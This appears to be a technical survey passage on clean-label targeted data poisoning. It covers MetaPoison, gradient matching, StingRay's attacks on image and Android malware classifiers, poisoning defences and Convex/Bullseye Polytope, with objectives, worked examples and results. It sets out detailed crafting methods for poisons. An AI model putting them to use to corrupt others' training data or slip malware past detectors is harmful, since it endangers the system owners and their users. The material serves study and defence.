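$$\min_{X_p} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(t, \text{frog};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p, Y;\, \theta).$$

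The first expression, called the adversarial loss, measures how far the trained network is from classifying the target as a frog. The second is the owner's training, which determines the network's weights $\theta^*$. This is a bilevel problem because one minimisation sits inside another. Goldblum and colleagues regard feature collision and other poisoning methods as indirect ways of approaching it.

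Solving the problem exactly would mean working out how each poison pixel affects an entire training run. MetaPoison looks only two training steps ahead:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1), \qquad X_p \leftarrow X_p - \eta\, \nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

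The training loss in both steps includes the poisons, so $\theta_2$ depends on their pixels. The last formula changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss after those two steps, with $\alpha$ and $\eta$ as step sizes.

Poisons made this way on a single surrogate model did not work on newly trained networks. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the adversarial loss over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training, so that the poisons would steer the victim toward the attacker's goal at any stage of its training. When a surrogate finished training, they restarted it from new random weights. In one test, reusing the original starting weights instead reduced the success rate from 60 to 51 per cent.

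MetaPoison first repeated the end-to-end setting of Poison Frogs, with pretrained weights and every layer trainable, and reached 100 per cent success with about 25 poisons and no blending. It then trained victim networks from random weights, using ten targets for each pair of classes and six networks for each target. With 500 poisons, or 1 per cent of the training set, between 40 and 90 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the classes. Feature-collision poisons made from dog images to attack bird images failed at every number of poisons tested. These poisons changed each pixel by at most 8 levels, apart from a small additional colour shift.

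Plots of the features suggest why MetaPoison works without a collision. In the layer just before the class scores, the poisons did not overlap the target, but the target still moved towards their class during training. In the earlier layers of a successfully poisoned network, the poisons lay among images of the target's class, so they resembled the target through most of the network. They joined the other images with their own label only in the last convolutional layer. The plots reduce many dimensions to two and show individual successful attacks, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how general it is.

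### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled target

Witches' Brew replaces the simulated training with a condition on gradients. A gradient lists how much the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the owner trained on the airplane photograph with the label "frog", its gradient would push the network towards classifying the airplane as a frog. The attacker looks for correctly labelled frog photographs whose combined gradient points in the same direction.

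Let $\Delta_i$ be the change to base image $x_i$, with each pixel limited to $\epsilon$, and let $F(x, \theta)$ be the network's output. The two gradients are

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(t, \theta), \text{frog}\big), \qquad g_\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta), \text{frog}\big),$$

and the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_\Delta \rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_\Delta\|} .$$

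The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary widely during training. Unlike the collision objective, the formula includes the weights of every layer. If the changes were unlimited, the target image itself would be a perfect solution, as it is for Poison Frogs with $\beta = 0$.

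The condition works because a small training step lowers any loss whose gradient forms an acute angle with the training gradient. If $\gamma$ now denotes this angle, $\alpha$ the step size and $C$ a bound on how quickly the gradient of the adversarial loss changes, it is enough that

$$\alpha\, C < \cos \gamma \cdot \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|} .$$

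This is the form in the proof by Geiping and colleagues; their stated proposition inverts the ratio of lengths. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed, because it requires the angle to stay acute throughout training. The attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the weights, and the training gradient also includes all the clean images. In the training run that they measured, the average cosine stayed positive throughout with the poisons and became negative without them.

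The attack needs only one pretrained surrogate model. On CIFAR-10, random crops and flips in the victim's training cut its success rate from 100 per cent to 32.5 per cent, but including the same kinds of transformation in the search for poisons raised it to about 91 per cent. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05 per cent of the training set with pixel changes of at most 8 levels worked 80 per cent of the time against ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Each ImageNet result comes from about ten targets, with one victim network per target. Making the poisons took less than four GPU-hours, compared with an estimate of more than 500 GPU-days for MetaPoison. Sleeper Agent, a later backdoor attack, also uses gradient matching.

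### Where collision and gradient matching coincide

The two methods are more closely related than they appear. Let $q(x)$ be the vector of class probabilities that the last layer computes from its scores $W f(x) + c$, and let $e_{\text{frog}}$ be the vector with a 1 for "frog" and 0 for every other class. For an image with the label "frog", the usual loss is $\ell = -\log q_{\text{frog}}(x)$. Its derivative with respect to the scores is $q(x) - e_{\text{frog}}$, and the chain rule gives

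$$\nabla_W \ell = \big(q(x) - e_{\text{frog}}\big)\, f(x)^\top, \qquad \nabla_c\, \ell = q(x) - e_{\text{frog}} .$$

In the last layer, both gradients depend on the image only through its features. If $f(p) = f(t)$, the correctly labelled poison and the mislabelled target therefore have identical gradients there, whatever the layer's weights are. When the extractor is frozen, only the last layer is trained, so a perfect collision already solves the matching problem. This restates, in terms of gradients, the previous section's equivalence between the poison and a mislabelled target.

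For an earlier layer $i$ with input activations $a_{i-1}(x)$, the gradient has the form

$$\nabla_{w_i} \ell = \delta_i(x)\, a_{i-1}(x)^\top ,$$

where $\delta_i(x)$ is the error passed back from the layers above. (A convolutional layer adds up such products over patches of the image.) In the first layer, $a_0(x)$ is simply the pixels. A frog and an airplane have different pixels and usually different activations in the layers that follow, so their gradients there generally differ even when their final features match. Once these layers change, the final features can separate, and then the last layer's gradients stop matching too.

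This suggests another reason why blending helps. With a blended poison, the first layer receives part of the target's pixels. Across 50 poisons made from different bases, the contributions of the individual frogs vary while the target's recurs. Blending may therefore work partly as a crude form of gradient matching in the early layers, although the experiments did not test this. Geiping and colleagues credit *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) with the observation that earlier poisoning attacks may align gradients as a side effect. One of that paper's two analyses of feature collision used a linear model, which has no earlier layers where gradients could fail to align.

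To compare the objectives directly, Geiping and colleagues kept the rest of their method fixed and changed only the quantity that the search minimised. One alternative was the objective of Bullseye Polytope, which arranges a group of poisons so that their average feature vector matches the target's. The victims trained from scratch with 1 per cent of the data poisoned:

| Objective | Six-layer network, pixel limit 32 | ResNet-18, pixel limit 16 |
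|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% | 1.25% |

Each figure comes from ten targets and eight victim networks per target, so the Poison Frogs objective succeeded once in 80 attempts on ResNet-18 and 42 times on the shallower network. Depth may explain the difference, since the derivation implies that a deeper network has more layers in which a collision leaves the gradients unmatched. However, the pixel limit was also twice as large for the shallower network, and the comparison does not separate these two possible causes. The 42 successes do show that training from scratch is not a complete defence against collisions, even though collisions failed at every budget in the MetaPoison experiments.

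An attacker can also try to match activations in several layers. Cinà and colleagues report that the polytope attacks do this and so rely less on the assumption that the feature extractor stays fixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes another variant of feature collision. When the attacker knew the victim's training data, this variant's success rate in end-to-end training was more than 20 per cent higher than that of the standard attack.

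### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Gradient matching still works in recent tests. *SAGE* used 500 poisons against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 20 trials for each limit on pixel changes. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 75 per cent of trials at a limit of 8, 95 per cent at 16 and 100 per cent at 22. The networks classified about 95 per cent of clean test images correctly, so clean-label poisoning does not require a weak classifier like the one in the Poison Frogs experiment.

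Average success rates hide large differences between targets. Huang and colleagues found that success varied strongly among 20 airplane images attacked with poisoned frog images. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) tested gradient matching against 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 and also found substantial variation between them, although the attack was generally effective. An owner concerned about particular inputs, such as one employee's face, therefore can't estimate the risk to those inputs from an average over random targets.

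Recent evidence on collisions is more limited. *SAGE* tested the original objective only in transfer learning, where the attack succeeded in 15 to 35 per cent of trials. It also tested Bullseye Polytope on a VGG-16 network trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The attack poisoned 250 of the photographs, changing pixels by at most 8 levels, and succeeded in 30 per cent of trials. A group of poisons built around feature similarity can therefore still affect a network that learns all its features from scratch.

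## Choosing and filtering a set of poisons: StingRay

Poison Frogs, MetaPoison and gradient matching all alter images by following gradients through a neural network. StingRay also applies to other kinds of classifiers, including those that use a fixed list of facts about each input instead of learned features. The attacker can change how each poison is made without changing the rest of the procedure, which is to keep adding poisons until a surrogate model misclassifies the target. Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on an image classifier, a detector of malicious Android apps and two systems that predict security incidents.

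### The procedure

The attacker first trains a surrogate model on whatever labelled examples they have. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random base example that already has the desired label and lies within a set distance of the target.
2. Change some of its features to resemble those of the target.
3. Estimate how much damage the new example does to the surrogate, and discard it if the damage exceeds a threshold.
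4. Otherwise, add it to the set of poisons and retrain the surrogate.

The loop stops when the surrogate assigns the target to the desired class and the set has reached a minimum size, or when the attacker reaches the limit on the number of poisons. The minimum provides spare poisons in case the owner filters some out. The attacker then releases the set only if the surrogate misclassifies the target and still performs well overall.

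The second step involves a trade-off. If the attacker copies only a few features, each poison looks more like an ordinary example of its class, but the attack needs more poisons. If the attacker copies many features, whoever labels the data may not give the poison the label the attacker wants.

StingRay uses two measures of damage to keep the attack hidden. The first, negative impact, applies to a single poison. In the main text, Suciu and colleagues approximate it by the difference in loss between a classifier trained with the poison and one trained without it. In the appendix, the procedure instead discards a poison if it changes the prediction on the target too much. The main-text definition protects against an owner who tests how each example affects general performance, and the appendix definition against an owner who already knows which input the model got wrong and is looking for the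 cause. Three of the four experiments set the threshold at 50 per cent, which fits the appendix definition better because a difference in loss has no natural percentage scale.

The other measure applies to the whole set of poisons and is called the performance drop ratio:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{performance of the poisoned classifier}}{\text{performance of the clean classifier}} .$$

Despite the name, a high value is good for the attacker. A ratio of 1 means no damage, and 0.97 means the classifier lost 3 per cent of its original performance. Performance means accuracy for the image task and F1 score for the other three tasks, where one class is much rarer than the other. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases the classifier catches.

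### Crafting poisoned images

The image version attacks a CIFAR-10 network with a validation accuracy of 78 per cent. It adapts an evasion attack known as JSMA, which ranks pixels by how strongly each one pushes the network's output towards a chosen class and then changes the highest-ranking pair. StingRay ranks pixels by their effect on the feature distance to the target instead. Suciu and colleagues define the score of pixel $j$ as

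$$S_t(x)[j] = \frac{\partial\, \|H_3(t) - H_3(x)\|_2}{\partial x_j},$$

where $H_3$ stands for the activations of the third hidden layer. Poison Frogs minimises the same kind of distance, but in the layer just before the class scores. The earlier layer is a compromise. Features there carry over better from one network to another, but matching them requires larger changes to the image.

The paper is unclear about how large these changes were. It says the poison lies within a pixel distance $\tau_D$ of the target, and sets $\tau_D$ below 3.5 per cent, "resulting in a target resemblance" of fewer than 110 pixels. Taken literally, this would make each poison a near-copy of the target, and an honest annotator would give it the target's label. Judging by the numbers, the limit seems to apply to changes from the base image. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ colour values, and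 3.5 per cent of these is about 108. Even if every change fell on a different pixel, 110 changes would affect only 11 per cent of the image's 1,024 pixels. The experimenters wanted to stay below 14 per cent, the largest share of altered pixels at which people in an earlier user study still labelled images correctly.

This limit restricts how many values change, but not by how much. A few strongly altered pixels can be easier to see than the small changes allowed in the dog-and-fish experiment, so the two limits are not comparable. The choice of desired class also helped the attacker somewhat, because it was always the network's second-best guess for the target.

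### Copying features between apps

Drebin, the malware detector, describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to read contacts or contains a particular web address. A linear support vector machine (SVM) takes these features directly and gives each one a weight, with no learned feature space in between. In the experiment, the attacker wants a malicious app to be classified as benign. Each poison is a benign app with about ten features copied from the malicious one.

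Each poison shares only some of the target's features, so no single poison collides with the target. Different poisons copy different features, and training on them together makes the classifier associate the target's features with the benign label.

Suppose, for example, that the detector gives every app a score of −1 plus the weights of its features, and calls the app malicious if the score is above 0. The target has four suspicious features with a weight of 1 each, so it scores 3. The attacker takes two benign apps that each score −1 and copies two of the four features into one and the other two into the second. Both poisons score 1 but are labeled benign. Training a linear SVM penalizes benign examples that score above −1. If training brings both poisons down to −1 or lower by changing only the weights of the copied features, each pair of weights must add up to 0 or less. The target's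 score then falls to −1 or lower, and the detector classifies it as benign.

If the two benign apps had started at −3, the poisons would have scored −1 from the beginning, so training would have had nothing to correct and the target would still score 3. Bases near the target are therefore useful if they also lie closer to the decision boundary. On real data, malicious training apps with the same features push the weights back up, so the attack needs more than two poisons.

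The attacker is more restricted in the other two versions and can only change some features of existing examples. One version attacks a linear SVM that uses tweets and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The attacker posts tweets about similar vulnerabilities that have no known exploit, using words that usually appear in tweets about the target. The other attacks a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attacker interferes with the blacklists that record malicious activity from each organisation's network.

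### Results on four tasks

Suciu and colleagues first tested an attacker with full knowledge of the victim:

| Task | Attacks attempted | Average number of poisons | Success rate | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 100 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Android malware detection | 1,717 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Exploit prediction | 1,932 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Breach prediction | 2,002 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

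The attack on exploit prediction rarely succeeded, although the average number of poisons was only 7. Attacks that lacked enough similar vulnerabilities to work with used up the budget of 20 poisons without succeeding, so this average must cover only the few successful attacks. The experimenters attribute the low success rate to the attacker's lack of control over most features of a vulnerability that come from outside Twitter.

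The 34 per cent success rate for breach prediction is an average of two scenarios. The attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time in one and 5 per cent in the other, where the attacker could influence fewer features. An assessor should therefore use the result from the scenario that more closely resembles their own system rather than the average.

For images, a ratio of 0.97 on a network with 78 per cent accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 2.3 percentage points, more than ten times the average loss in the dog-and-fish experiment. The experimenters traced the loss to other test images that resembled the target and were also misclassified as the attacker's desired class. They expected that more specific poisons would reduce this side effect but that the attack would need more of them.

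In the malware experiment, most failures occurred because the attack used up its budget of 425 poisons, about 0.5 per cent of the training set. Some targets may lie too far from the decision boundary, but the paper does not establish what makes them difficult.

*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) independently tested a simpler version of StingRay on a logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten sixes from eights, using 200 images of each. This version randomly changed unimportant features of a base image, rather than copying the target's features, and kept the result closest to the target. The most resistant image required poisons equal to 3.5 per cent of the training set, or about 14 images, and the model's overall performance barely changed.

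Ma and colleagues also found that the misclassified image lay very close to the new boundary, so later changes to the training data could reverse the error. In StingRay, the surrogate's prediction for the target is similarly easy to reverse, because the loop can stop as soon as the prediction changes and the set has reached its minimum size. The dog-and-fish attack, by contrast, usually caused the model to choose the wrong class with very high confidence.

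### Whether crafted apps keep their label

An attack on a malware detector also has to fool whatever labels the apps. For Drebin, this is VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as malicious if at least two of ten chosen products flagged it.

To test whether poisons would receive the benign label, Suciu and colleagues tried to build 25,482 apps for 549 targets. They could not produce valid files for 5,850 of these, and submitted the other 19,632 to VirusTotal. In 7,785 cases, VirusTotal returned malicious labels for apps labelled benign in the original dataset, probably because antivirus products had since begun to detect them. The researchers set these cases aside. Of the remaining 11,847 crafted apps, 10,536 (89 per cent) kept the benign label.

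This percentage applies to an attacker who starts from apps that VirusTotal still considers benign. As a share of everything submitted, it would be 54 per cent. The test also covered only features from the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, so it doesn't show how often apps with copied program code would pass.

StingRay assumes that the attacker cannot influence the labels, which may underestimate what attackers can do in malware detection. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) gave benign apps a malicious label by inserting a small file that antivirus products recognise as malware but that does not make the app behave harmfully. VirusTotal flagged all 160 of the modified apps they uploaded and none of the 20,284 apps they only repackaged.

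They then simulated a targeted attack on detectors trained with such labels. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of benign apps, five variants of the TikTok app labelled "malicious" (0.015 per cent of the training data) were enough to make three classifiers using Drebin's features flag the genuine app. At a stricter setting of 0.1 per cent, ten variants raised the success rate to 50 per cent on one classifier but achieved much less on the other two. These poisons are mislabelled, so the attack is not clean-label and does not need StingRay's careful copying. Anyone who trains a detector on antivirus labels has to consider both kinds of attack.

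### What limited knowledge costs the attacker

An attacker rarely knows everything about the victim. To measure how much each limitation weakens the attack, Suciu and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training instances, as well as the attacker's leverage, or which features they can change. Their model is called FAIL, after the initials of these four dimensions.

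In practice, an attacker may be able to read a feature but not change it. For example, they may know that a breach predictor uses an organisation's size but have no way to alter that size.

The experiments measure success on the surrogate and the victim separately. In the table below, the victim's figure counts only attacks that first worked on the surrogate, because a real attacker would not launch the others. All figures are percentages of the attacks attempted.

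| Attacker's limitation | Images: surrogate | Images: victim | Malware: surrogate | Malware: victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Knows 39% of image features; 20% of app features | 87 | 63 | 79 | 3 |
| Knows 66% of image features; 60% of app features | 84 | 71 | 77 | 12 |
| Network with one layer fewer; different SVM training method | 83 | 65 | 42 | 33 |
| Network with narrower layers; different SVM settings | 75 | 67 | 38 | 35 |
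| Has 70% of the training images; 10% of the training apps | 73 | 68 | 69 | 27 |
| Can change 50% of image features; 40% of app features | 80 | 71 | 32 | 32 |

Hidden features hurt the malware attack most. When the attacker knew 20 per cent of the features, the attack appeared to succeed 79 per cent of the time on the surrogate but succeeded only 3 per cent of the time on the victim. The example with four suspicious features shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the attacker knows only two of them and brings the sum of their weights down to 0. On a surrogate that uses only these two features, the target scores −1 and passes as benign. The victim also uses the other two, which still add 2, so the target scores 1 and is flagged.

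Hiding part of the image made much less difference. The experiments simulated missing features by cropping the border. A caption in the paper describes 39 and 66 per cent of the features as unknown, but these must be the shares the attacker knew, because removing six pixels from each side of a 32-by-32-pixel image leaves 39 per cent of it and removing three leaves 66 per cent. The attack may still have worked because the centre of a photograph usually contains most of the object.

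Hiding the network's architecture barely helped either. The attack succeeded 65 or 67 per cent of the time with a different architecture and 70 per cent with the correct one. Each figure comes from 100 attacks, so differences this small may be due to chance. Even with full knowledge, the success rate fell from 78 per cent on the surrogate to 70 per cent on the victim. The researchers attribute this drop to randomness in the software, which changed the order of the training examples.

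The same caution applies to leverage. When the attacker could change only part of the image, success on the victim ranged from 70 to 78 per cent. The researchers conclude that the restriction can make the attack stronger, but an improvement of eight points is no larger than the gap between two supposedly identical networks. The effect is clearer for malware, where limiting the attacker to features from the manifest cut the success rate from 50 to 32 per cent. The rate fell to 12 per cent when this attacker also had only 1 per cent of the training apps.

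More data did not always help the attacker. The researchers also tested attackers who had a mixture of the victim's training images and other images from the same source. The attack worked 69 per cent of the time with 45,000 images but 62 per cent with 50,000. They suggest that a larger share of outside images makes the attacker more likely to choose bases that the victim's training set doesn't contain. A poison may work better when the training set also contains its base image. This fits the malware results, where success fell from 27 to 21 per cent when the attacker's 8,514 apps came from outside the victim's training set instead of from inside it.

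For comparison, Suciu and colleagues ran JSMA as an ordinary evasion attack on a network that classified handwritten digits. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, but only 10 to 20 per cent of the time when the attacker used a different architecture and 18 per cent when the attacker had 70 per cent of the training data. StingRay seems to transfer better, though the two attacks used different datasets and StingRay targeted an easier class.

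The FAIL experiments left out the negative-impact filter to isolate the effect of limited knowledge. Their success rates and performance ratios with full knowledge are the same as the main results for images and malware, so the main results may also come from unfiltered poisons. The 70 and 50 per cent figures therefore may not show how well the attack works when it also has to avoid defences that test each example.

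Keeping features secret looks like the most promising protection for a malware detector. The owner of a model built on a public image network has few features to hide, and later attacks use groups of surrogate networks when the feature extractor is unknown.

### Three defences that look for harmful examples

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) tests each training example by comparing models trained with and without it. If the example reduces overall performance by more than a threshold, RONI removes it. Researchers proposed the method to protect spam filters from indiscriminate poisoning. A targeted poison may not reduce overall performance, in which case RONI does not remove it.

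Suciu and colleagues therefore built a target-aware version, tRONI, for an owner who has already discovered a misclassified input and knows its correct label. The method draws small subsets of the training data that each produce a model that classifies this input correctly. It adds one suspect example to each subset, retrains, and removes the example if too many of the resulting models misclassify the input. It repeats this with progressively lower thresholds to find less obvious poisons. The method can help investigate an error, but it can't protect an owner who doesn't know about it.

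Micromodels, the third defence, splits the training data by date and trains a separate model on each period. The models then vote on which examples look suspicious. The method assumes that an attack is short enough to affect only a few periods, and it needs reliable timestamps.

The table gives the share of successful attacks that each defence reversed, followed by the performance ratio afterwards:

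| Task | RONI | tRONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detection | 0%, 0.98 | 15%, 0.98 | Rejected all training data |
| Exploit prediction | 0%, 0.97 | 40%, 0.67 | 0%, 0.33 |
| Breach prediction | Timed out | 20%, 0.96 | 55%, 0.91 |

None of the defences could run on the image classifier. RONI and tRONI would have required training more than 50,000 networks for each threshold, and the images had no reliable dates. The malware figures cover only 97 successful attacks, because RONI timed out on the others.

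In exploit prediction, Micromodels identified the poisons but also removed many genuine examples of exploited vulnerabilities. The classifier lost two thirds of its performance, and none of the targets returned to the correct class. The best result was in breach prediction, where many features describe activity over time. Micromodels reversed 55 per cent of the attacks there. Suciu and colleagues conclude that existing defences, where applicable, are "easily bypassed", but this result shows that a defence suited to the data can undo many attacks, although the classifier loses some performance.

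Another experiment tested poisons with different levels of negative impact on the malware detector. RONI and tRONI missed most of the low-impact poisons. Lowering the threshold caught more of them but also removed more clean examples. This is a weakness of testing examples one at a time. If many poisons each contribute a little, as the two apps in the example do, removing any one of them may make little difference.

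### The objection about minibatches

Neural networks usually adjust their weights after each minibatch, a small group of training examples. Shafahi and colleagues, who include two of StingRay's creators, object that StingRay needs poisons to fill at least 12.5 per cent, and up to 100 per cent, of every minibatch, which they consider potentially unrealistic. Their own attack needs no control over minibatches and uses less than 0.1 per cent of the training data.

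In the image experiment, the percentages are the proportion of poisons in each poisoned batch. The experimenters first trained the network on clean images, then updated all its layers with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or 32 were poisons. They chose the proportion that worked best and continued until the attack appeared to succeed or the budget of 64 poisons ran out. This budget could fill two batches or supply four poisons to each of 16 batches.

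The poisons were therefore few but highly concentrated. If an owner shuffled 16 poisons into 50,000 training images, only about one batch in a hundred would contain a poison, and usually just one. The 70 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work in this situation. It also doesn't show whether the error would last, because further training on clean images might reverse it.

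Suciu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only some of the batches and that models often receive updates over time. This is plausible for a system that trains on new submissions as they arrive, if one contributor can supply a large part of an update. It is much less plausible if the owner mixes new submissions with a large store of older data before each update. This objection does not apply to the malware experiment, where the researchers mixed the poisons into the whole training set and trained the detector from scratch. The poisons, 77 on average, made up about 0.1 per cent of that set.

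## Reaching a feature extractor the attacker cannot inspect

The image version of StingRay matches features in an early layer, while Poison Frogs matches the final feature vector. If the attacker computes a collision in that final vector on a surrogate model, it often disappears on the victim's network because the two networks place the poison differently relative to the target.

In the two-pixel example, a surrogate with the extractor $x_1 + 10x_2$ gives both a frog poison at $(1, 0.4)$ and the airplane target at $(5, 0)$ the feature 5. Suppose the victim's extractor is $x_1 + 3x_2$. The second pixel is 0 in clean images, so their features are the same on both networks, and no test on clean images would reveal a difference. But the poison's feature on the victim is only 2.2, which is already on the frog side of the boundary at 3. Training therefore has little to correct, and the target,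 whose feature is still 5, stays on the airplane side.

An obvious remedy is to make the poisons collide with the target on many surrogates at once. Zhu and colleagues tried this with $k$ poisons $p_j$ and $m$ surrogate extractors $f^{(i)}$, minimising

$$L_{\text{FC}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\|f^{(i)}(p_j) - f^{(i)}(t)\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(t)\|^2} .$$

The division keeps a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

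Each added network makes a suitable poison harder to find. In the example, a poison that collides with the target on both networks must satisfy $x_1 + 10x_2 = 5$ and $x_1 + 3x_2 = 5$. The only solution is $(5, 0)$, the target itself. Real images have far more pixels, but each network also adds hundreds or thousands of such equations. When Zhu and colleagues used pictures of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, the fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost the whole fish in another.

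### Surrounding the target with poisons

Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed Convex Polytope, which does not require any single poison to match the target. It spreads several poisons around the target in feature space so that the target lies in their convex hull. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. In general, it contains every weighted average of the points whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Such an average is called a convex combination. The attacker solves

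$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\, \{p_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} f^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(t)\|^2}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad c_j^{(i)} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} = 1, \quad \|p_j - b_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where $b_j$ is the base image of poison $p_j$. The weights $c_j^{(i)}$ can differ between surrogates, so the target may sit in a different part of the hull on each network. Every iteration finds the best weights for the current poisons, moves the poisons by one gradient step and clips them to the pixel limit.

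A short proof explains why the hull matters. Let $w \cdot f(x) + b$ be the difference between the last layer's scores for the desired class and for some other class. If the layer assigns every poison to the desired class, this difference is positive for each of them. For a target in the hull, $f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j)$, and because the weights add up to 1,

$$w \cdot f(t) + b = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \big(w \cdot f(p_j) + b\big) > 0 .$$

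The same holds against every other class, so the layer assigns the target to the desired class too. Conversely, if the target lies outside the hull, a flat boundary can separate it from the hull, so some linear classifier accepts all the poisons and rejects the target. The earlier result for a single poison is the case where the hull is one point.

The proof requires the target to lie in the hull under the victim's extractor, but the attacker can only arrange this on the surrogates. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while the feature space has hundreds, so even a slight difference between networks will almost always move the target off the hull. Zhu and colleagues argue that being close may be enough. If the attack tolerates a gap of up to $\rho$, a collision succeeds only when the target lies within $\rho$ of a poison, while Convex Polytope succeeds anywhere in the larger region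 within $\rho$ of the hull.

The victim's last layer must also assign every poison to the desired class, so Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim overfit its data. In later tests with similar settings, victims still assigned only about 84 per cent of the poisons to their labelled class.

Two additions help the poisons work on unknown networks. The first is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons in the surrogates at each iteration. The poisons then have to work on many variants of each network, but the attacker doesn't have to store them all in memory. The second is for victims that retrain every layer. The attacker applies the objective to features at several depths of each surrogate, not only to the final ones. Zhu and colleagues expect a retrained network's shallower features to separate the poisons from the target less well than its final ones.

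### Moving the target to the centre

Once the target is inside the hull, the Convex Polytope objective is zero, and the search has no reason to move it any deeper. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found that the target therefore tends to end up near the edge. Their attack fixes every weight at $1/k$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(t)\|^2}$$

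under the same pixel limit. This draws the average of the poisons towards the target.

A numerical example shows the advantage of centring the poisons on the target. Let the target be at $(0, 0)$ in a surrogate's two-dimensional feature space. Bullseye Polytope might place three poisons at $(0, 4)$, $(-3, -2)$ and $(3, -2)$, whose average is $(0, 0)$. Convex Polytope could stop with the same triangle shifted up by 1.9, to $(0, 5.9)$, $(-3, -0.1)$ and $(3, -0.1)$. The target is still inside the triangle, as the weighted average of the poisons with weights $1/60$, $59/120$ and $59/120$, so the Convex Polytope objective is zero for both triangles.

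Suppose the victim's network places the target 0.5 lower relative to the poisons, at $(0, -0.5)$. The bottom edge of the centred triangle is at $-2$, so the target remains well inside, and any linear classifier that accepts the three poisons must accept the target. The bottom edge of the other triangle is at $-0.1$, so the target is now outside it. A horizontal boundary at $-0.3$ would put all three poisons in the desired class and leave the target in its own class. Starting from the origin, the target can move up to 1.79 in any direction within the plane before it leaves the centred triangle, but only 0.1 downwards before it leaves the other.

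Centring does not help if the victim's network moves the target out of the plane of the triangle, because then neither hull contains it. In a real feature space most directions lead off the hull, so the advantage of centring is probably smaller than in the example.

Aghakhani and colleagues compared equal weights with nine unequal sets to test whether the centre matters or any fixed weights would do. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on architectures missing from the surrogates. They also measured how evenly Convex Polytope spreads its own weights. The entropy averaged about 1.70 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five poisons. This is roughly the entropy of three equally weighted poisons, so some of the five contributed little.

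Zhu and colleagues had described the ensemble collision as the special case of their objective with equal weights. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong, and a standard identity shows the difference. On each surrogate, with $\bar f$ as the average feature vector of the poisons,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|f(p_j) - f(t)\|^2 = k\,\|\bar f - f(t)\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|f(p_j) - \bar f\|^2 .$$

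The first term on the right is the Bullseye objective, up to a constant factor. The second penalises spread among the poisons. A collision search has to shrink both terms, which forces each poison to resemble the target, while Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first, so the poisons' differences from the target can cancel out.

### Results on unseen networks

Both papers used CIFAR-10 and mostly the same design. The experimenters trained the surrogates and the victims on the same 48,000 images, then fine-tuned each victim on 500 others, including five poisoned images of ships. The attacker wanted a particular frog image classified as a ship, and the experimenters repeated the attack for 50 frog images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 out of 255. With frozen extractors, the attacker had 18 surrogates from six architectures. Six of the eight victims used these architectures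 with different weights, and the other two used new architectures.

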